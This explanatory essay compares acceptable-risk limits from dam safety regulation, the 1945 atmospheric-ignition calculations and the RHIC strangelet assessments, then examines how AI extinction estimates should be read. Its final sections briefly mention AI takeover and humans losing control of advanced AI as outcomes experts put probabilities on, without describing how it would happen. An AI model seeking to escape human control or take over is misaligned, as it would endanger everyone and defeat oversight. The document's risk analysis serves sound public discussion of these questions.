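| 10,000 | 1 in a million | Official review | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

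The last row shows that the limits stop tightening when the death toll becomes extreme. A dam that would kill 10,000 people if it failed, and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, is exactly at the limit. Its expected deaths are 0.01 a year, ten times the bureau's guideline for smaller disasters.

ANCOLD acknowledged that the flat part of its line was "without precedent" and described it as the lowest risk that engineers could realistically assure. It put this level at 1 in a million in 1994 and raised it to 1 in 100,000 in 2003. The dam regulator in New South Wales likewise had little confidence in any estimate below 1 in 100,000 a year. ANCOLD added that many old dams could not meet a stricter limit, so imposing one would mean abandoning them and losing their benefits.

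For each dam whose failure could kill 1,000 people or more, Corps headquarters must review the benefits and risks. The government may then tolerate a risk above the limit because of the dam's special benefits to society. The Corps would consider such an exception where failure is very unlikely and the dam already has state-of-the-art protection. It would also examine how far it could trust the estimate.

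The line flattens because of limits on what engineers can know and what owners can afford. Neither limit implies that the ten-thousandth death matters less than the tenth. Extending the line's slope to the world's population takes it far beyond the range in which engineers use it.

### Reading an F-N chart

A real dam can fail in several ways, which would kill different numbers of people. The Corps therefore also uses an F-N chart, which shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. The bureau instead plots each way of failing as a separate point, which it finds easier for decision-makers to understand.

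The agencies' joint chapter includes a worked example of a dam with three ways of failing. To draw the F-N curve, an engineer starts with the deadliest outcome and adds the probabilities of the less deadly ones in turn. The resulting curve includes these points, which the table compares with 0.001 divided by N:

| Deaths | Yearly chance of that many or more | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.4 in 100,000 |
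| 125 | 5.5 in 100,000 | 0.8 in 100,000 |
| 34 | 37 in 100,000 | 2.9 in 100,000 |
| 15 | 41 in 100,000 | 6.7 in 100,000 |

The dam's risk exceeds the limit at every point. The gap is widest at 34 deaths, where the risk is about 13 times the limit. The dam's expected deaths are 0.02 a year, which is 20 times the guideline.

The sloping part of the limit has a slope of minus 1, so a tenfold rise in deaths requires a tenfold fall in frequency. F times N equals 0.001 everywhere along it. For a dam whose failure would always kill the same number of people, this product is the expected deaths, so expected deaths are constant along the slope.

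For a dam with many possible death tolls, expected deaths are the sum of F over every value of N, starting at one. If a dam sat exactly on the Corps' line for every toll from 10 to 1,000, this sum would be about 0.0056 a year. The Corps applies both tests, and this dam would be right at the limit on the F-N chart but at more than five times the limit for expected deaths.

Such limits also apply to one facility at a time. The bureau does not add up the risks from separate dams on a river, even if a city lies below all of them. If each of its 360 dams and dikes had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, one would fail about every 28 years.

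### Aversion to large accidents

Some regulators use a steeper line. For sites that handle dangerous substances, Dutch authorities have used a guide value of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for those with 100 or more. This line has a slope of minus 2, meaning that ten times as many deaths require a frequency 100 times lower.

Suppose two lines start at 1 in 10,000 for 10 deaths. At 1,000 deaths, a slope of minus 1 allows 1 in a million, while a slope of minus 2 allows 1 in 100 million. The steeper line therefore permits only a hundredth as many expected deaths from the 1,000-death accident as from the 10-death one.

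People who favour the steeper slope point out that the public reacts much more strongly to a single disaster than to the same number of deaths in separate accidents. The Bureau of Reclamation and the Corps observe that more than 100 people may die on American roads in a day without much notice, but an airliner crash that killed as many would be international news. A disaster can also do harm that a count of deaths leaves out, such as destroying a community, overwhelming hospitals or costing more than a regional government can pay. ANCOLD mentions the psychological effect of many deaths on the community where the victims lived.

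The main argument against the steeper slope is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose the failure of one dam would kill 10 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The failure of another would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 10 million chance. The first dam has 0.001 expected deaths a year and the second has 0.0001. On the steeper line, the first dam just meets its limit, but the second exceeds its limit tenfold. An owner who follows the line will spend money on the second dam, although making the first one safer could prevent up to ten times as many deaths.

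Opponents can also say that news coverage is a poor guide to harm, and that analysts should count economic and social damage separately instead of hiding it in the slope. In practice, the steeper line also soon requires probabilities that nobody can check. The two American agencies already describe estimates below about one in a million as extremely uncertain.

The more of the other damage dam owners can count directly, the stronger the arguments against the steeper slope seem. These arguments depend on treating a large loss as the sum of many small ones, which is harder to defend for extinction because nobody would be left to recover.

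The American agencies' explanation of their limits is a little confusing. The Corps says that society is more averse to many deaths in one event than to a larger total from many small accidents. Taken literally, this would require a slope steeper than minus 1, because a slope of minus 1 gives 100 deaths in one accident the same weight as 100 deaths in separate accidents. The limits for American dams do tighten as the death toll rises, but only enough to keep expected deaths constant, so they aren't evidence that engineers give extra weight to catastrophes.

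### When an existing dam exceeds the guideline

An owner cannot easily give up a dam that supplies a town with water or protects it from floods. When the estimated risk is too high, the bureau first considers how confident its engineers are in the estimate. If confidence is low, the bureau usually investigates further. If confidence is high, it looks for ways to reduce the risk.

The engineers must also write a "dam safety case", an argument that considers the estimate together with the dam's design, condition and past performance. A good case can justify leaving a dam above the line as it is for now, or repairing one below it. The bureau then gives the dam a priority rating from 1 to 5. A dam with the highest priority typically shows direct evidence of a problem that could make it fail, while one with the lowest needs only routine monitoring.

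Permanent repairs take years, so owners use interim measures to reduce the risk. The cheaper ones include rehearsing the emergency plan, inspecting the dam more often and stockpiling repair materials nearby. Keeping the reservoir lower is more effective but reduces the water and power the dam can supply. The bureau does not require that these measures bring the risk below the guideline.

DEECA, the environment and water department of the Australian state of Victoria, gives rough deadlines for dams above the limit in its *Guidance Note on Dam Safety Management* (2024). The operator should take steps such as lowering the reservoir or installing a warning system within a year, and make any temporary structural changes within two. A major permanent upgrade can take up to about ten years. If failure becomes imminent, the operator must act immediately.

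A dam may therefore exceed its risk limit for a long time. A dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year would have about a 1% chance of failing during a ten-year wait if its owner took no interim measures. Regulators accept some of this risk because the dam already exists and closing it would also do harm.

Owners with several unsafe dams have to choose which to repair first. The Corps describes a conflict between equity, which means giving everyone the same basic protection whatever it costs, and efficiency, which means spending money where it does the most good. Its limit is based on equity, so the Corps aims to bring a dam's risk down to the limit regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. Cost matters more once the risk is below the limit, where ALARP determines how much further to reduce it.

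### Stricter treatment of new dams

ANCOLD's 2003 guidelines make the whole line ten times stricter for new dams and major enlargements than for existing dams, and lower the limit on individual risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. The designer of a new dam can choose a better site or use modern methods, while the owner of an old one may have no practical way to make it as safe. HSE reasons similarly about new housing near chemical plants.

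The Corps applies the same numerical limits to new dams but expects modern designs to achieve lower risks. The Bureau of Reclamation wants a new dam's risk to be "comfortably below" its guideline. After a major repair, it has generally aimed for a risk one-tenth of the guideline, partly because more people may later move downstream and new data may raise the estimated risk of floods or earthquakes.

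The bureau also forbids designers from removing standard safety features to save money just because the calculated risk would still be below the limit. It considers this a misuse of risk analysis. Dam engineers must therefore follow good practice even when they meet a numerical limit, and an AI developer who adopted the limit without the accompanying duties would be adopting only part of the system. How strict the adopted limit should be would depend on whether AI resembled an existing dam or a new one.

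### How engineers estimate the chance of failure

The bureau's engineers begin by describing each plausible way a dam could fail as a sequence of physical events. In one of the bureau's examples, water seeps through fractured rock beneath a dam. As the reservoir rises, the water starts to wash soil out of the dam's base. Nothing filters or blocks the moving soil, so a channel forms beneath the dam. Workers fail to stop the leak, the top of the dam collapses and the reservoir escapes.

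They then estimate the probability of each event, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reservoir reaches the dangerous level once in 10 years. Erosion then starts one time in 100, nothing filters the soil one time in two, a channel forms one time in five, and workers fail to stop the leak one time in two. Multiplying these gives 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 1 in 20,000 a year. This is half the basic guideline of 1 in 10,000, but five times the tolerated level if the failure would kill 100 people.

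Specialists use published methods to calculate the frequency of floods and earthquakes. For most of the later events, such as whether erosion starts, engineers have little data, so they rely on expert judgement. A team lists the facts that make an event more or less likely, such as the type of soil or past leaks. Its members start from a neutral probability of 50%, or from the frequency of similar events at other dams, and adjust it up or down for these facts.

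A facilitator challenges estimates that seem unreasonable, and the bureau advises against giving outliers the same weight as the rest. This probably makes the results more consistent, but it could reduce the influence of the one engineer who has noticed a real danger.

To estimate deaths, engineers consider how severe the flood would be and how much warning people would have. The bureau's method draws on about 60 past floods and dam failures over 100 years. None of them suddenly flooded a very large city, so engineers sometimes use computer simulations for such places.

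Critics say expert judgement is fallible and open to psychological biases. The bureau replies that an error of a factor of two or three should have little practical effect, because the numbers are only one part of the safety case. That is a good defence for deciding which dams to repair first, but a weaker one for showing that a dam meets a limit, because errors multiply along with the probabilities. If the four judgements in the invented example were all too low by a factor of two, the true probability would be 16 times higher, or 1 in 1,250 a year.

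Dam engineers can at least compare their estimates with a long record of failures. One study from the 1980s found about 1.4 failures per 10,000 dam-years in the United States, many of them at small earth dams. Later studies found a rate of about 0.8 per 10,000 for dams that had survived their first five years. The basic guideline is therefore close to the historical failure rate. The record provides much less support for a claim that a particular dam has a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

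### Teton Dam

The bureau's own Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976 as its reservoir filled for the first time, killing 11 people. Tests before construction had shown that the fractured rock beneath the site would need large amounts of grout, a cement mixture that seals cracks. To use less grout, designers decided fairly late to dig out much of the broken rock and fill the trenches with compacted soil. That soil, which water could easily wash away, lay directly against open cracks in the rock.

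The trenches were a new design, but they looked like a type the bureau had used many times, so its engineers did not immediately recognise the danger. The bureau created its dam safety programme in response to the disaster. It says its engineers would now check such a change for new ways of failing and adjust the design. That seems likely for this mistake, but the method still depends on someone realising that a familiar-looking design is new.

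In February 2017, damage to the spillway at Oroville Dam in California forced more than 180,000 people to leave their homes and led to over $1 billion of reconstruction. The dam itself did not breach, so the incident did not count as a failure under the traditional approach. The bureau now assesses such incidents but has no numerical guideline for them.

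## Risks to everyone assessed in advance: the first nuclear test and particle colliders

The American guidelines for dams stop tightening at about a thousand deaths, so they offer little guidance on risks to everyone. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some physicists asked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Before a particle collider opened near New York in 2000, others asked whether it could destroy the Earth. Both groups concluded that this would not happen. People now draw two very different limits on extinction risk from these episodes. One is three in a million, which Arthur Compton supposedly set for the bomb. The other is one in a quadrillion (a million billion) a year, which another physicist derived for the collider from rules on nuclear waste.

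### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make light nuclei in air or water fuse (join together and release energy), according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse as well, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere or ocean.

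At Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, said in a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314 that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". The best-known account of the calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test.

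Despite that date, physicists seem to have assessed the risk before the test. Jason Matheny, when he directed the Georgetown University think tank CSET, told Axios that they made the calculations only afterwards, but Bethe's recollection and a letter that Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 suggest otherwise. Teller thought the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". They had evidently reached conclusions by July 1945, though less secure ones, so the margins in LA-602 may be better than those they relied on at the time.

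### How LA-602 ruled it out

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up nearly four-fifths of the air and has less stable nuclei than oxygen. They also considered hydrogen, in case an explosion raised clouds of steam from the sea, and judged it less dangerous. Their argument about nitrogen runs as follows:

1. A bomb heats a volume of air until some nitrogen nuclei move fast enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and fuse. Two of them can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart with a great deal of energy.
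2. These products collide with nearby nuclei and heat the air further.
3. The hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons. Electrons give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to this radiation, it escapes without keeping the air hot.
4. If fusion heats the air faster than radiation cools it, the hot region can ignite the air around it. If radiation removes energy faster, the reaction dies out.

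The physicists divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production and called the result the "safety factor" (*Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Physics Today). The reaction can spread only if the factor falls below 1. When they were unsure of a value, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the magnesium reaction.

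Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. At lower temperatures, radiation removed energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplied it. The factor shrank as the air got hotter, reaching its lowest value of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, whereas the centre of a fission bomb reaches only millions of degrees.

A factor of 1.6 is a small margin, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because helium nuclei would escape from a smaller one and take their energy with them. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The physicists thought that at most 1% would, which raises the amount to at least 150 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the bomb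 tested in 1945.

Another form of cooling sets in as the fireball grows. Light crossing a large volume of hot air picks up energy from the electrons through Compton scattering and carries it away. According to the summary of LA-602, this extra cooling would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with much larger bombs, although Physics Today takes the summary to mean that such bombs might still ignite the atmosphere.

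The safety factor at 100 billion degrees means that fusion would have to heat the air 1.6 times faster than calculated just to keep pace with the cooling. The probability of that depends on how wrong the physicists' values could have been, which they did not try to quantify. The safety factor therefore cannot be converted into a probability of disaster, such as three in a million.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended by noting a "distant probability" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide, because of ground shock and radioactive contamination. They also called further work highly desirable, since their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

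Later work removed most of this doubt. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The people who went ahead with the test in 1945 did not have this result, only a strong argument with some acknowledged gaps.

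### Compton's three in a million

The famous figure of "approximately three in one million" comes from a March 1959 article in *American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck. She described a conversation with Compton, who had run the Metallurgical Laboratory, another part of the bomb project. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton said that he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved to be higher than that figure. She wrote that calculation then put the chance slightly lower, and the project continued.

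Buck's account gives a limit of three in a million, above which Compton would have stopped, and an estimate that the actual chance was slightly below that.

The estimate is almost certainly wrong. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found no probability of disaster in LA-602, nor any result from which someone could derive one. Bethe had rejected the figure in 1976, writing that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. When Kent asked him about it through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large.

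The limit could still be genuine, because Compton did not need a calculation to decide what risk he would accept. Kent thinks Compton probably did state it, since he lived until 1962 and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the whole world. This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence. Kent also notes that the article caused no controversy, so Compton may have felt little pressure to respond.

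If Compton did set the limit, he set it for unusual circumstances. He told Buck that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity, but he was apparently willing to accept a three-in-a-million risk to avoid a Nazi victory. Germany surrendered two months before the test, which removed the main reason for accepting the risk, but nothing in Buck's account suggests that Compton lowered his limit. AI Impacts describes the figure as the only documented attempt to decide what risk of ignition was acceptable. It is at best one scientist's judgement, as someone else remembered it more than a decade later.

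AI Impacts points out that a three-in-a-million risk of death is about the same as that of a single skydiving jump, but a skydiver risks only one life. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the same chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

Some press accounts give Compton's limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter than his actual limit of three in a million, or about one in 333,000. The physicist Max Tegmark has since named the probability of losing control of an advanced AI the "Compton constant".

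### Fermi's supposed 10%

Some writers attribute a much larger estimate to Enrico Fermi. According to CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), he privately put the chance of global ruin at "about ten percent" on the day of the test. Matheny more cautiously attributed the figure to "one account". The evidence for it is poor, but if accurate, it would be a striking precedent for the AI estimates of 10% or more.

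People who knew Fermi remembered him joking about the risk. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, recalled being annoyed when Fermi offered to take wagers on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Slashdot excerpted the oral history that contains this recollection. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Fermi was mocking Teller's worry. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also treats the bets as a joke, made when physicists already knew that ignition was impossible. Because nobody could collect on a bet that the world would end, the odds offered reveal little about what the person offering them believes.

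CounterPunch also mentions that Groves drafted a press release in case the explosion killed Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer and the other observers. The release was a precaution against a bigger explosion than expected, not against the end of the world, since nobody would have survived to read it.

James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched the test and found the flash so long and bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. He wrote that people had joked about the possibility a few minutes earlier. His fright is not evidence that the physicists who had done the calculations expected a disaster.

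### The collider and the strangelets

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, sends gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring at almost the speed of light and makes them collide. The collisions reach about four trillion degrees and briefly recreate the kind of matter that existed just after the Big Bang.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes how the safety question became public. In 1999, a year before RHIC started, readers of *Scientific American* wrote to ask whether it could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. He added that RHIC might produce "strangelets", particles of a hypothetical substance called strange matter, and that someone might worry that a strangelet would convert the ordinary matter around it into more strange matter. Wilczek said that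 such a disaster was not plausible, but his letter still set off a wave of media inquiries.

Kent lists what would have to be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth. Strange matter must be stable, and some strangelets must have a negative charge, since nuclei would repel positive ones. RHIC must be able to make negative strangelets that last long enough to do harm. A strangelet must then survive being slowed by ordinary matter. Finally, it must fuse with nuclei and keep growing until it consumes the planet.

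Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to investigate. They reported in September 1999 that theory "firmly excluded" the danger, and offered a separate argument from the survival of the Moon. Around the same time, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz made an argument from exploding stars. They were physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning a similar experiment.

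### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

The Moon argument estimates the risk from collisions that already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon's surface for about 4.5 billion years, with no atmosphere to stop them. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets often enough, one would probably have consumed the Moon by now.

The Brookhaven panel used the Moon's survival to estimate the maximum risk that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet. On the panel's original, most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make one, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 on the Moon. If RHIC's chance were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made one on average. There would then have been a 37% chance that they made none and the Moon survived, so its survival would hardly be surprising. The Moon's survival therefore limits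 the estimated risk to about 1 in 10,000 at most, but cannot show that it is lower.

Even this figure is generous, because rejecting a risk with 95% confidence requires conditions in which about three strangelets should have appeared, for the same reason that an aircraft manufacturer would need three billion flight-hours without a failure. At that confidence level, the figure would be about 3 in 10,000.

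The CERN physicists argued that strangelets made by collisions in space would end up inside newly forming stars and blow them up, so astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. If the destruction were very slow, stars would instead be brighter than they are.

The panel revised its calculations in 2000 and lowered its figures by a factor of ten. The table gives the revised figures and those from CERN, all for RHIC's planned ten-year run.

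| Evidence | What the argument assumes | Highest possible risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy is a good model | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moon | Gold-like nuclei hitting iron at a lower energy are a good model | 2 in a million |
| Moon | Iron hitting iron at a lower energy is a good model | 2 in 100 billion |
| Stars | A strangelet would destroy the Earth slowly, over up to a billion years | 2 in a million |
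| Stars | A strangelet would destroy the Earth quickly | 2 in 100 million |

The Moon figures differ by a factor of 500,000, depending on which collisions count as similar to those at RHIC. The closest match would be gold hitting gold, but Kent (2000) points out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the Moon gives no useful figure for those collisions. The speeds also differ, because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it slowed down, whereas one made at RHIC could be nearly at rest.

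The CERN physicists based their argument on stars partly to avoid that problem, but their argument has its own gap. If strangelets decayed after a few years, almost none made in space would last long enough to reach a star, but one made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth. Johnson observes that each group found a weakness in the other's argument. Any claim of a very small risk is vulnerable to errors in the safety argument behind it.

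### A bound is not an estimate

All the figures in the table are upper bounds, values that the true risk is argued not to exceed. A bound of 1 in 100,000 is consistent with a risk of 1 in 100,000, one in a trillion or zero. Kent says that if current theory is right, the risk from RHIC is exactly zero. The bound therefore doesn't mean that physicists believed RHIC had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth. By contrast, Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for AI is his estimate of how likely extinction is.

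A bound can still justify an experiment. Kent suggests that anyone who wants to rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the true risk was equal to it.

The Brookhaven panel's first report fails this test badly. It described two of its Moon results as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them was consistent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent doubts that the panel would have accepted such a risk and thinks it may have misread its own result. The result looks overwhelming because, if a disaster at RHIC were certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), a decimal with more than 4,000 zeros after the point. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the exponent would also be divided by 10,000, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−1), or 37%.

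The CERN physicists made a similar mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a 2 in 100 million chance of disaster, which their bound allows, the expected number of disasters would be one, and the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

After Kent criticised the "comfortable margin", the panel withdrew it and, in its revised report, declined to say what bound would be acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003. By 2016 the laboratory had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment, according to Johnson, a law professor. He contrasts this with the US Environmental Protection Agency and the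 Food and Drug Administration, which often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person when they regulate private companies.

(Older texts give the panel's weakest original bound as 1 in 5,000. Kent corrected this to 1 in 10,000 in 2015, after Johnson could not reproduce his figure.)

### Kent's limit of one in a quadrillion

Kent first converted the bounds into expected deaths, using a world population of six billion. The CERN physicists' main bound, 2 in 100 million, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest of the panel's revised bounds allows 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for instance through radiation. A risk at the CERN bound should therefore be at least as unacceptable. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But multiplying a probability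 by the number of deaths is standard in dam safety, and there is no obvious reason why the method should become invalid when the number is large.

Kent then looked for an existing policy from which to derive a limit. He chose the rules of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board for burying solid nuclear waste, and his reasoning has three steps:

1. The board limited the risk from rare natural events that could cause severe radiation injuries at a disposal site to one in a million a year.
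2. Such an event would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five as the number, the policy tolerates 5 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.000005, expected deaths a year.
3. A disaster that killed six billion people should not have more expected deaths than that. Dividing 0.000005 by six billion gives slightly less than one in a quadrillion a year.

Kent thinks the acceptable risk should be well below this figure, because people are usually willing to pay extra to avoid a very large loss. The CERN bound works out at 2 in a billion a year, about two million times higher than this figure. Compton's 3 in a million would be about three billion times higher if the whole risk fell in one year.

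Kent's stricter limit also counts people who would never be born. He supposes that humanity could survive another billion years with a steady population of ten billion and lifespans of 100 years. That gives 10 billion × 1 billion ÷ 100, or 10¹⁷, future lives, ten million times the number alive at any one time. The limit then has to be ten million times lower, or about 1 in 10²² a year.

This stricter limit depends almost entirely on a guess about how many people will live in the future. AI Impacts cites estimates that range from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴. Kent's method would turn these into limits from about 1 in 10¹⁸ to about 1 in 10⁵⁹ a year. A limit this uncertain is not much use as a regulation, though a risk of 10% would be far above it at either end of the range.

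Kent thinks that if future people never exist, both they and we suffer the loss, but he concedes that both answers raise difficulties. He cites the board's rule that people living in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now. The rule seems too weak a basis for counting unborn lives, because it protects people who will exist and does not address whether it is bad if future people never exist.

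### Objections to the limit

The most questionable step in Kent's derivation is converting individual risk into expected deaths. The board's figures apply to the most exposed people near a disposal site, who usually number between a few and a few hundred. If one in a million a year is read as a limit on each person's risk, the same limit would apply to extinction, and it would be a billion times looser than Kent's.

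Kent argues that a thousand deaths are at least a thousand times as bad as one, so the permitted probability has to fall as the death toll rises. The American dam guidelines follow this rule between 10 and 1,000 deaths, and the Dutch rules for chemical sites are stricter. The principle is well established for ordinary disasters, but Kent extends it to a death toll millions of times larger. His limit also depends on the policy he started from. The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year would have given a limit 200 times looser, or about one in six trillion a year.

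Critics also objected that Kent had ignored the experiment's benefits. He partly agreed, since RHIC could lead to discoveries that save lives. But defending the experiment by its benefits means conceding that the risk is not negligible and arguing that it is worth taking, which RHIC's defenders had not done.

Others found the limit impossibly strict and feared that it would stop many activities besides collider experiments. It would be hard to meet by observation, because the panel's weakest revised bound would have to be a billion times lower. That would require evidence equivalent to the survival of a billion Moons. Kent replied that more theoretical work and a gradual series of experiments before the full one could have lowered the bounds considerably.

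At least one bound meets even his stricter limit. Physicists also considered whether a collider could make empty space collapse into a more stable state, which would destroy the Earth and eventually everything else. The Brookhaven panel derived a bound of 2 in 10³⁶ from the enormous number of similar collisions that have happened naturally in the part of the universe that could have affected us. AI Impacts is sceptical of this argument because nobody could be alive to observe a collapse that had already reached them.

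Some of those involved at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the risk with natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might kill everyone. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive, the risk of extinction from asteroids is perhaps one in a billion a year. On this view, an artificial risk smaller than that is acceptable. This "asteroid test" is a million times looser than Kent's limit, but the main CERN bound still narrowly fails it.

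Kent rejects this comparison with natural risk because an unavoidable risk does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not easily defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable by deflection. However, Kent accepts that many thoughtful people find the comparison reasonable, and the American nuclear safety goals, which limit added risk to 0.1% of background risk, rest on a similar one. Applying the same percentage to the asteroid risk would give a limit of one in a trillion a year, still a thousand times higher than Kent's.

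### The argument from theory alone

The Brookhaven panel replied with more basic arguments that did not depend on evidence from the Moon. In theory, strange matter was unlikely to be stable at all. If strangelets did exist, they would probably have a positive charge and be harmless on Earth. The panel was most confident that collisions like those at RHIC could not produce them. Its revised report called these arguments sufficient, although nobody could quantify them.

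If that is right, Kent's limit is irrelevant, as Bethe thought Compton's was. Kent did not try to refute the theoretical arguments, and he accepted that relying on them might be defensible. He objected that Brookhaven had also used the bounds to reassure the public.

The theory behind the bomb calculation was probably stronger than the theory behind the collider assessment. Physicists in the 1940s understood the electrical forces between nuclei well, whereas nobody had observed strange matter. Wilczek himself had called the production of some kind of strangelet "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" only months before the panel reported. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, two Harvard physicists who accepted that RHIC was safe, wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm fears of a total disaster. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have neither a comparable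 theory nor an agreed way of calculating the risk, so nobody can give Bethe's answer for AI.

Kent advised agreeing on a limit well before an experiment and involving experts who have no stake in it. If Buck's account is accurate, Compton chose his limit beforehand, whereas Brookhaven's panel called its margin comfortable only after calculating it.

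## Choosing an AI estimate and checking what it measures

Adrian Kent could criticise the collider bounds because the physicists had published their assumptions. Most AI estimates come with none. They are a sentence in an interview or an answer to a survey question, so anyone who sets one beside a risk limit first has to check:

- which outcome it covers, such as extinction, AI takeover or something vaguer
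- the period in which that outcome would happen
- whether it assumes a condition, for example that someone builds superintelligence
- which safeguards it takes for granted

These details can matter more than the number. News coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic included two estimates of about 10% that measure very different things. Evan Hubinger's is the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. The other comes from more than 270 experts in a study by MIT's AI Risk Initiative. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. They defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005, and a cyberattack that was expensive enough could meet the definition without killing anyone.

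### Outcome and period

A vague estimate can still be useful if it sets an upper limit on a more specific one. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." Extinction surely counts as things going that badly, so he cannot consistently put its probability above 25%, though he could put it at 20% or 1%.

Other warnings contain no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The quote describes a takeover and gives a rough period, but some readers would take "meaningful" to mean 1% and others 30%, so it cannot be used in a calculation.

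Shendruk and the Los Angeles Times both shortened Hubinger's ten years. The summary at the top of the newspaper's *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes them to "this decade", although the article itself gives the period correctly.

Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, but gives no time period. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. The two estimates are compatible if he thinks some of the risk comes later. But he also told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, so the difference between the two figures probably means little.

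### Conditions and safeguards

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, amounts to an estimate of a nearly 100% chance of human extinction if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. An unconditional estimate also has to account for the chance that nobody builds it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that such a system will exist this century, and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. Their unconditional estimate is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, leaving aside other ways AI could cause extinction.

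Hubinger's estimate is not conditional on superintelligence being built, so it already allows for the chance that superintelligence does not arrive within ten years. If he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving in that time, and that no less capable AI could kill everyone, his estimate would imply a risk of more than 20% from building it.

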